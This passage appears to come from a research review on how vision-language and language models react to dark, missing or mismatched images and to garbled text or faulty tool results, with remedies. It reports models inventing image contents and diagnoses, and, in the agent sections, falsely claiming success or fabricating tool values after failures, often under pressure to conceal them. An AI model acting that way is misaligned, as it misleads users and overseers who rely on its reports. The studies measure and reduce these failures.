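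In a small pilot, Qwen2-VL reliably gave a confidence score only when the prompt included a sample reply, which had a confidence of 85. With that prompt, it gave about 0.90 in almost every case, so its average barely changed between conditions. Ferdous accepts that the prompt may be partly responsible.

Its token probability was much more useful. The table covers the eight conditions in which Qwen2-VL made at least five errors.

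| Condition | Errors in 100 answers | Error-detection AUROC, stated confidence | Error-detection AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light, severe | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Glare, severe | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light, medium | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Shrinking, severe | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Glare, medium | 7 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Motion blur, severe | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Shrinking, medium | 5 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
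| Compression, severe | 5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In the other 11 conditions, the model made two errors at most, so their AUROCs mean very little. On clean photographs it made one, and the AUROC of 0.92 for token probability means only that this wrong answer scored lower than about 91 of the 99 right ones. Ferdous's 95% interval of 0.86 to 0.97 overstates the precision, because it comes from resampling the same 100 answers, which can only repeat that one error and can't show how another would rank. The seven moderate degradations are better evidence because token probability beat stated confidence in all of them, although each has only 5 to 13 errors.

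Severe low light is the exception. It cut accuracy by 77 points, but average stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and average token probability by 0.057. Neither measure separated the few right answers from the many wrong ones at all well. SmolVLM failed in the same place, with accuracy falling from 0.97 to 0.42 and a token-probability AUROC of 0.54. (It stated a readable confidence in only one of 15 pilot attempts, so Ferdous didn't test its verbalized confidence.)

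SmolVLM's average token probability dropped from 0.935 to 0.838 in severe low light and stayed above 0.90 in every other condition. Someone tracking the average over a hundred photographs could have noticed that something had changed, even though the score was no help with any single photograph.

Temperature scaling worsened Qwen2-VL's calibration on dark photographs. On clean images, the model was right 99% of the time but its stated confidence was slightly lower, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence. In severe low light, the same adjustment increased the expected calibration error from 0.650 to 0.756. Hekler and colleagues had found the same side effect in image classifiers that were underconfident on clean data.

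Ferdous recommends using token probability to decide when to hand over to a person, and checking image quality separately before the model runs to catch dark images. That seems sensible, but the evidence comes from two small models and artificially degraded photographs of one kind. The multiple-choice format also did not let the models refuse to answer. Ferdous cites an earlier test of three commercial models, in which higher refusal rates on corrupted images were associated with better calibration.

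### Larger models and medical images

In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 40 models on 24,894 questions about medical images, including scans, X-rays and tissue slides. They used 18 types of degradation, such as the streaks that appear when a CT scanner takes too few measurements. For each type, three radiologists set a mild level, which left the diagnostic features intact, and a severe level, which made diagnosis difficult but still possible. Because the images still contained the information needed for a diagnosis, any drop in accuracy had to come from the models reading them badly.

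The models could reply only with a letter, so Liu and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question ten times and checking how often the answers agreed. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that chose option $i$ out of $K$, the confidence is

$$C = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1. With four options, a nine-to-one split gives 0.77 and a seven-to-three split gives 0.56.

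They then subtracted accuracy from average confidence. The gap was positive for every model and grew as the images got worse, so confidence fell by less than accuracy. Liu and colleagues call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after the finding that people with little skill tend to overrate themselves. The 40 models lost only 3 to 9 percentage points of accuracy between clean and severely degraded images, though the paper describes this as a collapse. GPT-5, for example, went from 70.3% to 64.3%. If its confidence hadn't changed at all, the gap would have grown by only 6 points, which is much smaller than the failure on dark food photographs.

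The growth of the gap is more informative than its size, because the confidence scale doesn't match accuracy. A seven-to-three split scores 0.56, where most people would say 70%. Liu and colleagues also report that weaker models tend to have larger gaps, but this is partly arithmetic, since the less accurate of two equally confident models must have the larger gap.

Larger models lost no less accuracy than smaller ones. Qwen3-VL lost 6.8 points with 235 billion parameters and 6.6 with 30 billion. Gemma 3 lost 8.6 points with 27 billion parameters and 6.9 with 4 billion.

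### When the inputs contradict each other

An input can also be clear but wrong, such as a soundtrack from a different video. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) studied this in ten models that take video, sound and text together. They started with three inputs that all showed the same thing, such as a guitar, and asked for a fact about it, such as how many strings it has. They then replaced one, two or all three inputs with material about something else. Each question included an option to decline to answer.

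With two of the three inputs replaced, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its average token probability only fell from 99.7% to 98.5%. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because Gemini declined to answer 20% of these questions and the confidence figure includes those refusals. The benchmark counted nearly all of them as errors, since a person could usually still find the answer, and they make up almost two thirds of the total errors. Declining with high confidence is different from stating a wrong fact with high confidence, and it is a fairly reasonable response when the video shows a guitar, the sound is thunder and the text describes a dog.

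Replacing all three inputs gives stronger evidence of a problem. The human annotators judged that declining to answer was right for 97.6% of these questions. Gemini 2.5 declined 59.6% of them and mostly gave a factual answer to the rest. Its average confidence over all its responses was 96.9%. Among the other models, the share of questions declined ranged from 15% for VideoLLaMA2 to 81% for Gemini 2.0.

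Asking models to reason step by step had mixed effects. It brought most models' overall rate of declining to answer closer to the human rate, but Gemini 2.0's rate on fully replaced questions fell from 81% to 51%. It also made token probability useless as a warning. Six of the eight models with available probabilities were at or near 100% confidence whatever the researchers replaced. A likely reason is that once a model has written an argument for option B, the letter B follows almost automatically, so its probability measures how well the answer fits the argument rather than whether the evidence supports it. Engineers who want a measure of confidence from a model that reasons before answering should probably use something else, such as agreement between several separate attempts.

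The models also relied much more on text than on the other inputs. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points, compared with 6.1 for the video and almost nothing for the sound, although people could recognize the subject about equally well from each. A model that relies this much on text may still answer at length when the image is missing.

### Describing images that nobody sent

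In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. The questions covered 20 categories, such as X-rays, number plates, birds and circuit diagrams. GPT-5 judged the responses, counting a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt.

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They produced mirages over 60% of the time on average when given no added instructions. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas number plate, BYR 3342. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the right textbook details for the tissue it named.

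In a second version of the test, Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base all statements on "the visual evidence in the data", and the figure rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Researchers often use such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. When there is no image, the instruction still implies that one exists, and the models responded as if it did.

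Chat applications noticed the missing image more often than the same companies' models did through their programming interfaces, perhaps because the applications add safeguards. But adding a line to the prompt stating that there was one attachment raised the applications' mirage rates to similar levels. A user is unlikely to type that line, but software that passes images between programs might well add it automatically. If the upload then fails, the prompt will falsely state that an image is attached.

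The invented content can do harm. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without sending any images. Diseases outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt claimed that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which pushed the model towards naming something. But a patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could still get a false report of cancer.

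In principle, a missing image should be much easier to detect than a dark one, because the network receives no image data. Models do sometimes say that the image is missing, so they can evidently detect it. They fail mainly in the later steps, where they need to use that information to mention the missing image in the answer.

### How much the question gives away

Asadi and colleagues also ran six standard benchmarks with the images or video frames removed. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without the images and 62% with them.

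These results are better evidence about the benchmarks than about whether the models noticed the missing images. Most of the prompts required the model to select exactly one answer, so pointing out the missing image would have broken the instructions. Some of the accuracy is also luck, since random guessing among four options scores 25%. But 44% on questions with up to five options is too high for luck alone, so the wording of the questions must contain a good deal of information about the answers.

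Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had presumably learned which answers tend to go with which questions.

GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when the prompt said that someone had removed the image and asked for a best guess than when the prompt left the image out without saying so. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently in the two cases, and that when it answers as if it can see an image, it uses patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it answers with an explicit guess. The test covered only one model, and the added sentence also asked for a written reason, which may have affected the score.

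One proposal is to clean benchmarks by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The lower figure, which is below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing, isn't a fair measure of how well the model uses images. The cleaning leaves only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so their wording often suggests a wrong answer.

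### Why ordinary training allows it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training objective. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer $A$ a high probability, given the question $Q$ and the image $V$. Suppose one model makes the best possible use of both, and another makes the best possible use of the question alone. The difference in their training loss is

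$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I(A; V \mid Q)$ is the information the image adds once the question is known. If a yes-or-no question leaves the answer completely open and the image settles it, ignoring the image costs 0.69 nats. If the answer is "no" 95% of the time for questions with that wording, ignoring the image costs only 0.20 nats. Training on many questions of the second kind puts little pressure on the model to look.

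The loss also doesn't measure how a model responds to a missing image, because every question in ordinary training data comes with the image it is about. Two models with equally good training scores can therefore behave completely differently when the image is absent. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had been given the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. People tend to collect medical images because they show something wrong, which would explain why the invented diagnoses lean towards disease.

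### Can a probe detect a mirage?

A model might also ignore an image it is given. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activations of two open models, Ovis2.5 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (32 billion).

An answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so the researchers compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question with the image removed. If the two answers matched and were worded similarly, they labelled the original mirage-like. If the model replied that it couldn't answer once the image was removed, they labelled the original genuine. To keep the probes from learning only which topics go with which label, they reworded each question several times and looked for pairs in which one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another to a genuine one.

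Linear probes trained on such pairs were right 57% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 45% to 67% of the time. The activations therefore seem to contain information beyond the wording. However, the upper end of the probes' range is probably too high, because some of the best results came from single attention heads (small units that move information between tokens), and Ben-Levi and colleagues picked the best head by its score on the test data.

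Another kind of probe reached 98% using the difference between the model's activations with and without the image, so it requires running the model twice. The labels also come from comparing those two runs, so the probe's input contains much of the information that determined the label. The probe may be a useful detector, but the 98% isn't strong evidence that a model's activations in a normal, single run encode whether it is ignoring the image.

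Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the question's wording alone. In the other, it builds a false image internally and answers from that. They found the mirage label easiest to read on a benchmark of radiology questions whose wording gives few clues to the answer, which fits the hypothesis. They didn't test whether changing the activations would prevent mirages.

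For blur, Zhang's probes of vision encoders gave more direct evidence that information gets lost on the way to the answer.

### Checking the image against the question

A program can detect a missing image by counting attachments before it calls a model, but an image unrelated to the question is harder to catch. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for unrelated images that runs before the model answers and needs no training of its own.

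The check uses a ready-made CLIP encoder, which places images and text in a shared space where matching ones lie close together. At each layer of the encoder, it compares every patch of the image with the question and averages the similarity of the ten closest patches. If the image shows what the question asks about, the similarity should rise in the later layers. The final score is

$$S = 0.5\,s_{\text{final}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{late}} + 0.15\,(s_{\text{late}} - s_{\text{early}}) + 0.1\,m$$

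where $s_{\text{final}}$ is the ordinary CLIP similarity of image and question, $s_{\text{early}}$ and $s_{\text{late}}$ are the patch averages in the two halves of the encoder, and $m$ is the slope across layers. The difference between late and early layers helps because any X-ray is somewhat similar to any question about X-rays. If that general similarity is about the same in all layers, the subtraction removes most of it.

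The researchers tested the check on 19,004 pairs of images and questions. A quarter of the pairs had the right image, and the rest were split equally among a wrong image of the same kind, an image of a completely different kind, and a black image. They define the mirage rate as the share of all pairs that have a bad image and still get an answer, so a model that answers everything scores 75%. The 14 models, which include Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, scored between 57.3% and 75%. Even the best one answered about 76% of the questions with bad images. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 are among the newest models in any of these studies, but the leading models of late 2026 are newer and may have different rates.

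Used alone, the check cut the mirage rate to 7.5% of all pairs. Since 75% of the pairs had bad images (unrelated or blank), it let through 10% of the bad images. It correctly sorted 83.5% of all pairs into related, unrelated and blank. The 16.5% it got wrong include the 7.5% with bad images that it passed. The remaining 9% of pairs must be good images that it rejected, or mix-ups between unrelated and blank images. Only 25% of the pairs had good images, so the check may have rejected up to 36% of the good images.

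Miah and colleagues also combined the check with a test for blank images, a rough sorting of images into medical and natural, and the model's own judgement of whether the image fits the question. Their best version had a mirage rate of 6.4% and an accuracy of 88.4%, but just prompting Qwen2.5-VL-72B to classify the image before answering gave an accuracy of 88.7%. Weaker models called most images related whatever the prompt, so this works only for capable models. The result suggests that some mirages come from prompts that ask only for an answer, and engineers can easily change those prompts.

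### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues changed the training data instead. They paired each question separately with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and an image of a different kind. For the last three, they trained the model to decline to answer and explain what was wrong with the image. In an earlier stage, they trained the connection between the vision encoder and the language model to match questions with their images.

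Across 15 training runs on ten models, some trained with several random seeds, the method reduced the share of bad images that produced a mirage from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. Mirages on black images disappeared. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, the mirage rate fell from 38% to 5%, and accuracy on normal questions stayed within one point of the original.

The method causes the model to refuse some valid images. Across four runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed, it refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid images. Engineers using the method would therefore have to measure the refusal rate of each model they train before releasing it.

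The table shows the remedies on the same scale, but the studies used different images and judged the answers differently, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Remedy | Bad images that still led to an answer or mirage | Valid images refused |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment check alone | 10% | Up to 36% |
| Alignment check with other signals, best version | 9% | Up to 21% |
| Training to decline | 3% to 18% | 3.5% to 25% (one model, four runs) |

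The training seems to work because of the examples of bad images. Teaching the model to refuse in general did not have the same effect. Training directly with the loss function that Ahmed and colleagues derived from their theory left the mirage rate near its original level. The matching stage in the final method uses a different loss, so their proof doesn't cover it.

Most of the remaining mirages involve wrong images of the right kind, and some of those may be impossible to catch. If someone asks whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia and the system supplies another patient's X-ray, nothing in the image or the question reveals the mistake. Ahmed and colleagues tried to exclude such cases and found only 2 in the 3,000 training pairs they audited. The exact mirage rate for wrong images of the right kind is uncertain, because two people who checked a sample of responses disagreed on 46 of 140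 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 with a black image.

Both remedies deal with blank or irrelevant images, and neither study tested images that were relevant but degraded. A photograph of ramen at 15% brightness isn't black, and it still shows what the question asks about. A model trained to decline black images might decline this one too, or it might treat it as valid and name the wrong dish as confidently as before. An obvious next experiment would be to add heavily degraded images to the training data, with declining as the target response. The difficulty would be deciding how degraded an image must be before the model should decline, since Qwen2-VL still named 92% of the dishes correctly at 30% brightness.

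## Do language models notice when their text input is corrupted?

Language models usually notice a fault that comes with an error message, and misspelled text clearly changes their internal activations. But their confidence may barely change when a question is garbled, and they accept many false statements that look normal.

Bad input for a text model can be a question full of typos, a retrieved passage that is false or irrelevant, or a wrong result from a tool such as a calculator or a database. All of these can occur without anyone trying to manipulate the model.

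Studies of corrupted text measure a model's reaction by its token probabilities, its stated confidence, or behaviour such as hedging or refusing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these measures aren't interchangeable, so the studies' figures are hard to compare directly.

### Misspelled questions

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, mainly tested diffusion language models. An ordinary (autoregressive) language model writes one token at a time, left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, beginning where it is most certain. It can use the text on both sides of a blank, so one might expect it to cope better with typing errors than an autoregressive model.

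Their main subject was LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it 400 school maths problems, once in clean form and once after a program had swapped some of the characters. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities $\kappa_i$ that the model assigned to the tokens as it filled them in:

$$c = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \kappa_i\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

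| LLaDA 8B | Clean problems | Misspelled problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.560 | 0.373 |
| Average confidence | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.428 | 0.610 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.666 | 0.575 |

A probe on the model's activations separated clean from misspelled problems with an AUROC of up to 0.997, so the activations contained information about the corruption. A misspelling breaks a familiar word into an unusual series of tokens, which makes this result less surprising. Misspellings lowered accuracy by almost 19 points but confidence by only 0.6. On the misspelled problems, the model's average confidence was only 0.0022 higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

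The extremely high confidence is partly due to how the confidence scores are scaled. LLaDA gave more than 0.95 confidence to 99.2% of its wrong answers on misspelled problems, while LLaMA 3 8B, an autoregressive model of the same size, did so for 2.2%. Temperature scaling cut LLaDA's figure to 0.4% and its calibration error to 0.133, but the AUROC stayed at 0.575.

Yadav and colleagues also compared the error-detection AUROC of two diffusion models and two autoregressive ones.

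| Model | Type | Clean | Misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | Autoregressive | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 0.624 | 0.612 |
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 0.666 | 0.575 |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 |

The autoregressive models' confidence was more useful than the diffusion models' on misspelled problems. But the figures don't support the paper's further claim that misspelling damages diffusion models' confidence more. The AUROC of LLaMA, an autoregressive model, fell the most, by 0.113, and the average gap between the two types was about the same on clean problems (0.07) as on misspelled ones (0.06). LLaMA's lead over LLaDA, a diffusion model, on misspelled problems could also be due to chance.

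Swapping characters is harsher than most real typing errors. Another test used real misspellings from a Wikipedia list, which changed about 16% of the words and none of the numbers. LLaDA's AUROC fell only to 0.633. Its accuracy was 76.5%, higher than the 56% on clean problems in the main test, so the two runs probably differed in some other setting too.

### Does the model silently repair the question?

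Yadav and colleagues attribute the high confidence to silent repair. On this account, the model turns the garbled problem into a coherent one and solves that, so its confidence applies to the repaired version.

Suppose a baker in a problem makes 48 rolls and sells 15, and a swap turns 48 into 84. A model that answers 69 has solved the problem it received and has good reason to be confident. But the user meant 48, so the benchmark's answer is 33 and 69 counts as wrong. Only 46% of the misspelled problems kept all their numbers intact, but changed numbers don't explain the poor ranking, because the AUROC on that 46% was even lower, at 0.550.

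To test the idea, the researchers asked LLaDA to rewrite each problem it had answered wrongly as a clean problem, and then solve its own version. On average, LLaDA recovered 74% of the original numbers in its rewrites. It then gave the right answer in 23% of cases, the same wrong answer as before in 27%, and a different wrong answer in the other half.

LLaDA can therefore restore much of a garbled problem when asked to, but it is less clear that it does so when it answers directly. If its first answer had come from a stable repaired version of the problem, solving the rewritten problem should usually have produced the same answer. But the test can't rule out that the model repairs the problem silently, because it can make new mistakes when rewriting or solving it.

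A simpler explanation is that LLaDA may just be overconfident in general. It gave more than 0.95 confidence to all its wrong answers on clean problems, where there was nothing to repair. LLaMA recovered about as many of the numbers as LLaDA did, but its confidence was at least 0.9 on only 34% of its errors, so being able to repair a question evidently doesn't make a model certain of its answer.

### Can an alarm for garbled text predict wrong answers?

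Yadav and colleagues argue that an alarm on the input can't help rank answers, because its score depends only on the question. This is true of rival answers to the same question. If two candidate answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and the alarm subtracts 0.3 from both, their order doesn't change.

However, the error-detection AUROC compares answers to different questions, each with its own alarm score, so the alarm will help if the model makes more mistakes on questions with higher scores. That has to be tested, and here the alarm did badly. The probe's misspelling score had an error-detection AUROC of 0.533 or 0.548, depending on how the researchers trained the probe, and adding the score to the model's confidence raised the AUROC only from 0.575 to 0.581. These measurements are better evidence against the alarm than the general argument is.

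The test was also hard for the alarm because the program had garbled every problem at the same rate. If half the problems were clean and half were misspelled, with accuracies of 56% and 37%, an alarm that separated the two groups perfectly would have an error-detection AUROC of about 0.59, which is still weak but better than near chance.

A signal from the question alone can be more useful if it is trained to predict the model's mistakes. A probe trained to do this from LLaDA's activations for the question, before any answer existed, scored 0.647, while a similar probe on the activations for the answer scored 0.720. So the question contains information that helps rank answers across questions, although the answer contains more. But probes on the answer helped on only five of 11 benchmarks and made the ranking worse on one, so they aren't a general solution.

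The best method was to generate more answers and check whether they agreed. One extra answer gave an AUROC of 0.711 and ten gave 0.842, but each extra answer requires another full run of the model.

### When false evidence is worse than none

Many systems now let a language model search documents or call other software while it works on a task. These systems, usually called agents, can receive bad input at every step.

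Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Don't Blindly Trust It* when bad evidence is worse than no evidence. Their agent had up to eight steps to search, look things up and answer each question, which required facts from several encyclopedia pages. They varied only the search results, keeping the prompt and available actions the same. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its words overlapped with those of the correct answer.

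| What the search returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Paragraphs from the wrong pages | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Related pages that don't contain the answer | 9.5 | – |
| A misleading first result, then correct evidence | 39.1 | – |

Repeated bad evidence was worse for the agent than no evidence. A single misleading result did much less harm, because the agent could recover once the search worked again.

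The very low scores don't necessarily mean that the agents believed what they read. When given paragraphs from the wrong pages, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps, so many runs probably ended without a real answer. Qwen scored 11% on a fact-checking test with only a few possible labels, well below random guessing. An agent that keeps searching may well be reacting to the irrelevance of its results, but it doesn't answer from memory, as it did when given no evidence.

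A small test with a faulty calculator is clearer evidence of misplaced trust. Zhang and colleagues shifted the calculator's results by about 10%. On 100 maths problems, Qwen answered 83% correctly with a working calculator, 52% without one and 14% with the faulty one.

The agents also gave some signs of trouble that they didn't act on. Qwen was more likely to fail when it used more hedging words in its first step. A simple classifier could predict failure from the first step alone, using these words and the overlap between the query and the search result. The classifier's AUROC was 0.75 when the only bad evidence came from related pages.

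Simple repairs helped only partly. Warning the model that its tools might be unreliable brought modest gains. Another repair was to repeat each query and accept the result only if the replies were consistent. With heavily corrupted evidence, this rejected nearly all the bad results Qwen received, but Qwen then had to rely on its own limited knowledge. The same repair made Llama-3.1-8B perform worse. Repeating a query also wouldn't expose the faulty calculator, because it returned the same wrong value every time.

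### Error messages and plausible wrong values

Agents notice a fault much more often when the tool reports it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced one fault into tasks such as booking travel or managing files, and used a language model to judge whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Six models did so 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an error message, and 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked properly, so the wrong values raised the rate by only 32 percentage points.

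Kraishan changed numbers by 20% to 60% or removed an item from a list, and no agent could be expected to catch every such change. A fuel level that exceeds the size of the tank is visibly wrong, but a share price that is 30% too high can look normal if the agent has nothing to compare it with.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply, noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families, but they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The judge relied on what the agent wrote, so a model that noticed a fault and worked around it without comment counted as not noticing. The lower rate might therefore reflect less reporting rather than less detection.

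Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied tool results that contained no usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the result didn't support or gave a false reason for declining. With a standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest responses when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success, 45.3% of responses were dishonest if a marker reading "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, 23.3% if the value was garbled, and 3.5% if the result broke off before the value. These figures include answers that repeated the marker or the garbled characters as if they were the value, which would mislead a user less than an invented value would.

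Adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. Kraishan had also added a line, telling agents to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but it had no effect. One likely reason for the different outcomes is that the faults Sethi and colleagues used were visible in the result, unlike a plausible wrong number. Their instruction also gave the model something specific to write when retrieval failed. But every result in their benchmark was unusable, so the improvement doesn't show how often the model would reject a good one.

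A model may notice a fault and still not report it honestly. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed models a tool failure and asked them to respond to the user. GPT-5.6 Terra falsely claimed success in 25% of its responses and Claude Sonnet 5 in 34%. These two models and a third made false claims mostly when the prompt demanded a definite choice or pushed them to conceal the failure, and almost never when the prompt was neutral. The overall rates therefore reflect how the models respond to pressure more than whether they notice failures.

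When the prompt required separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action, the rates fell to 2% and 0%. These models are among the newest in any of the studies of bad text, but the leading models of December 2026 are newer and may behave differently.

### Input that contradicts what the model has learned

A false statement is easier for a model to detect if it contradicts what the model learned in training. The model might then warn the user, or it might correct the statement without telling them, which introduces an error if the input was right and what the model learned was wrong.

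*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to turn short structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some facts were true, some were false because a program had swapped in other real names or dates, and some involved invented names. Another language model, Kimi K3, then rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each text expressed the input.

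With Kimi as the judge, texts based on false facts scored only 0.049 points lower than texts based on true ones. The difference was 0.177 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less well with human raters. Even the smaller difference may come from the judge. In a sample that people also rated, Kimi's scores were higher than the human scores by 0.35 points for true facts but by only 0.16 for false ones, and that 0.19-point gap is larger than the 0.049-point difference.

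In individual cases, a model corrected the false value. For example, when given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the real year, 1620, even though the prompt had told it to keep the values exactly as given.

The models sometimes identified the facts as false. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to classify the input as true, false or fictional, the two largest were right 52% and 54% of the time, while the three smallest were close to the 33% expected from guessing. But the large models expressed input they had classified as false (average score 4.92) almost as faithfully as input they had classified as true (4.94).

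The task required faithful wording, so this isn't a mistake by the models. But a user who sees only the finished sentences gets no hint that the data behind them may be wrong. A system that needs such a warning should have the model check the facts as a separate task, which will work only for facts the model has learned.

### Judging their own answers

Poorly calibrated confidence on corrupted input may be part of a more general problem. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on ordinary questions. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. The models stated an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time.

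The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The researchers gave each model a person's sex and current age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. They could calculate the actual chance from official life tables.

| Permitted error | Average stated confidence | Actual chance |
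|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Accuracy rose by 82 points between the hardest and the easiest version, but confidence rose by only 46. The same effect is well known in people. Michael and colleagues attribute it to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, so that difficulty changes accuracy more than confidence.

Corrupting a question also makes it harder, so a model whose confidence responds too weakly to difficulty will become overconfident on corrupted questions even if it detects corruption correctly. The reasoning models underreacted to difficulty much less. On the life-expectancy questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. But those questions contained nothing false or garbled, so the result may not carry over to corrupted input.

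In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the on-device language model that Apple makes available to app developers. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% and was slightly worse than guessing at detecting its errors (AUROC 0.47). They also gave it 110 questions built on a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist, and it answered 69% of them with high confidence. Three other small models did so for 7% to 26%, so a rate that high isn't inevitable for models of that size.

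Pandey and colleagues got better results by having the system generate five answers and decline to reply if the answers disagreed. On a test set of 76 false-premise questions, confident answers fell from 75% to 3%. But under the same rule, the system replied to only 28% of ordinary factual questions. It got 83% of those right, so it correctly answered about 23% of all the ordinary questions, compared with 43% before. Much of the improvement on false premises may therefore come from declining more often in general.

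Training can also change stated confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a method that cut the share of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers given with confidence above 0.5 from 92.2% to 4.0% on one set of questions. Accuracy stayed at about 36%. With so many wrong answers, lower confidence overall would produce much of that change, even if the model became no better at telling which answers were wrong.

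### How far the comparison with vision holds

The probes in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* and the probe of LLaDA showed that a network can represent damage to an image or text while its output hardly responds to it. For every ten points of accuracy lost, LLaDA's confidence fell by about 0.3 points, the stated confidence of Ferdous's vision-language food model fell by about 0.4 on very dark photographs, and the confidence of the ResNet-50 that Su and colleagues tested fell by about six. In this respect, LLaDA is much more like the vision-language model than an ordinary image classifier.

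The gap between detecting damage and predicting errors also appears in both fields. It results from what the two measures compare, so it is not evidence that the networks share a fault.

The closest parallel is how models handle missing evidence. Vision-language models describe images that nobody sent, and agents report values that their tools never returned. Both problems are worse when the surrounding text implies that the evidence arrived, for example through a mention of an attached image or a status field reading "ok". Vision-language models are built on language models, so the two probably have something in common here.

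The greatest difference from corrupted images is that false text can look undamaged. Blur and glare follow the physics of lenses and light, so a monitor can often measure them without knowing what the picture shows. A spelling checker can similarly detect garbled words. But the dates 2013 and 1620 are equally well formed, so no measure of text quality can show which is correct. A system has to compare the statement with its own knowledge or with another source, much as a car compares its camera with its radar.

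Text is also easier to restore than images. No processing can recover detail from a photograph taken in almost no light, but a reader can usually tell what a misspelled word was meant to be. High confidence in the answer to a misspelled question is therefore often justified.

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can also ask what the user meant, and a vision-language model could ask for another photograph. Asking is an easy way to respond to doubt, but many benchmarks give no credit for it. Yadav and colleagues scored only the final answer, so a request for clarification would have counted as an error.

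Mirages and unnoticed misspellings plausibly share a cause, but so far this is only a suggestion. Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to training data in which every question comes with its image. That explanation doesn't fit misspelling as well, because internet text is full of typing errors. Training may instead lack examples of replies that point out the errors. Another possible cause is that a model's confidence changes too little with difficulty, which could affect any model that reads damaged input.

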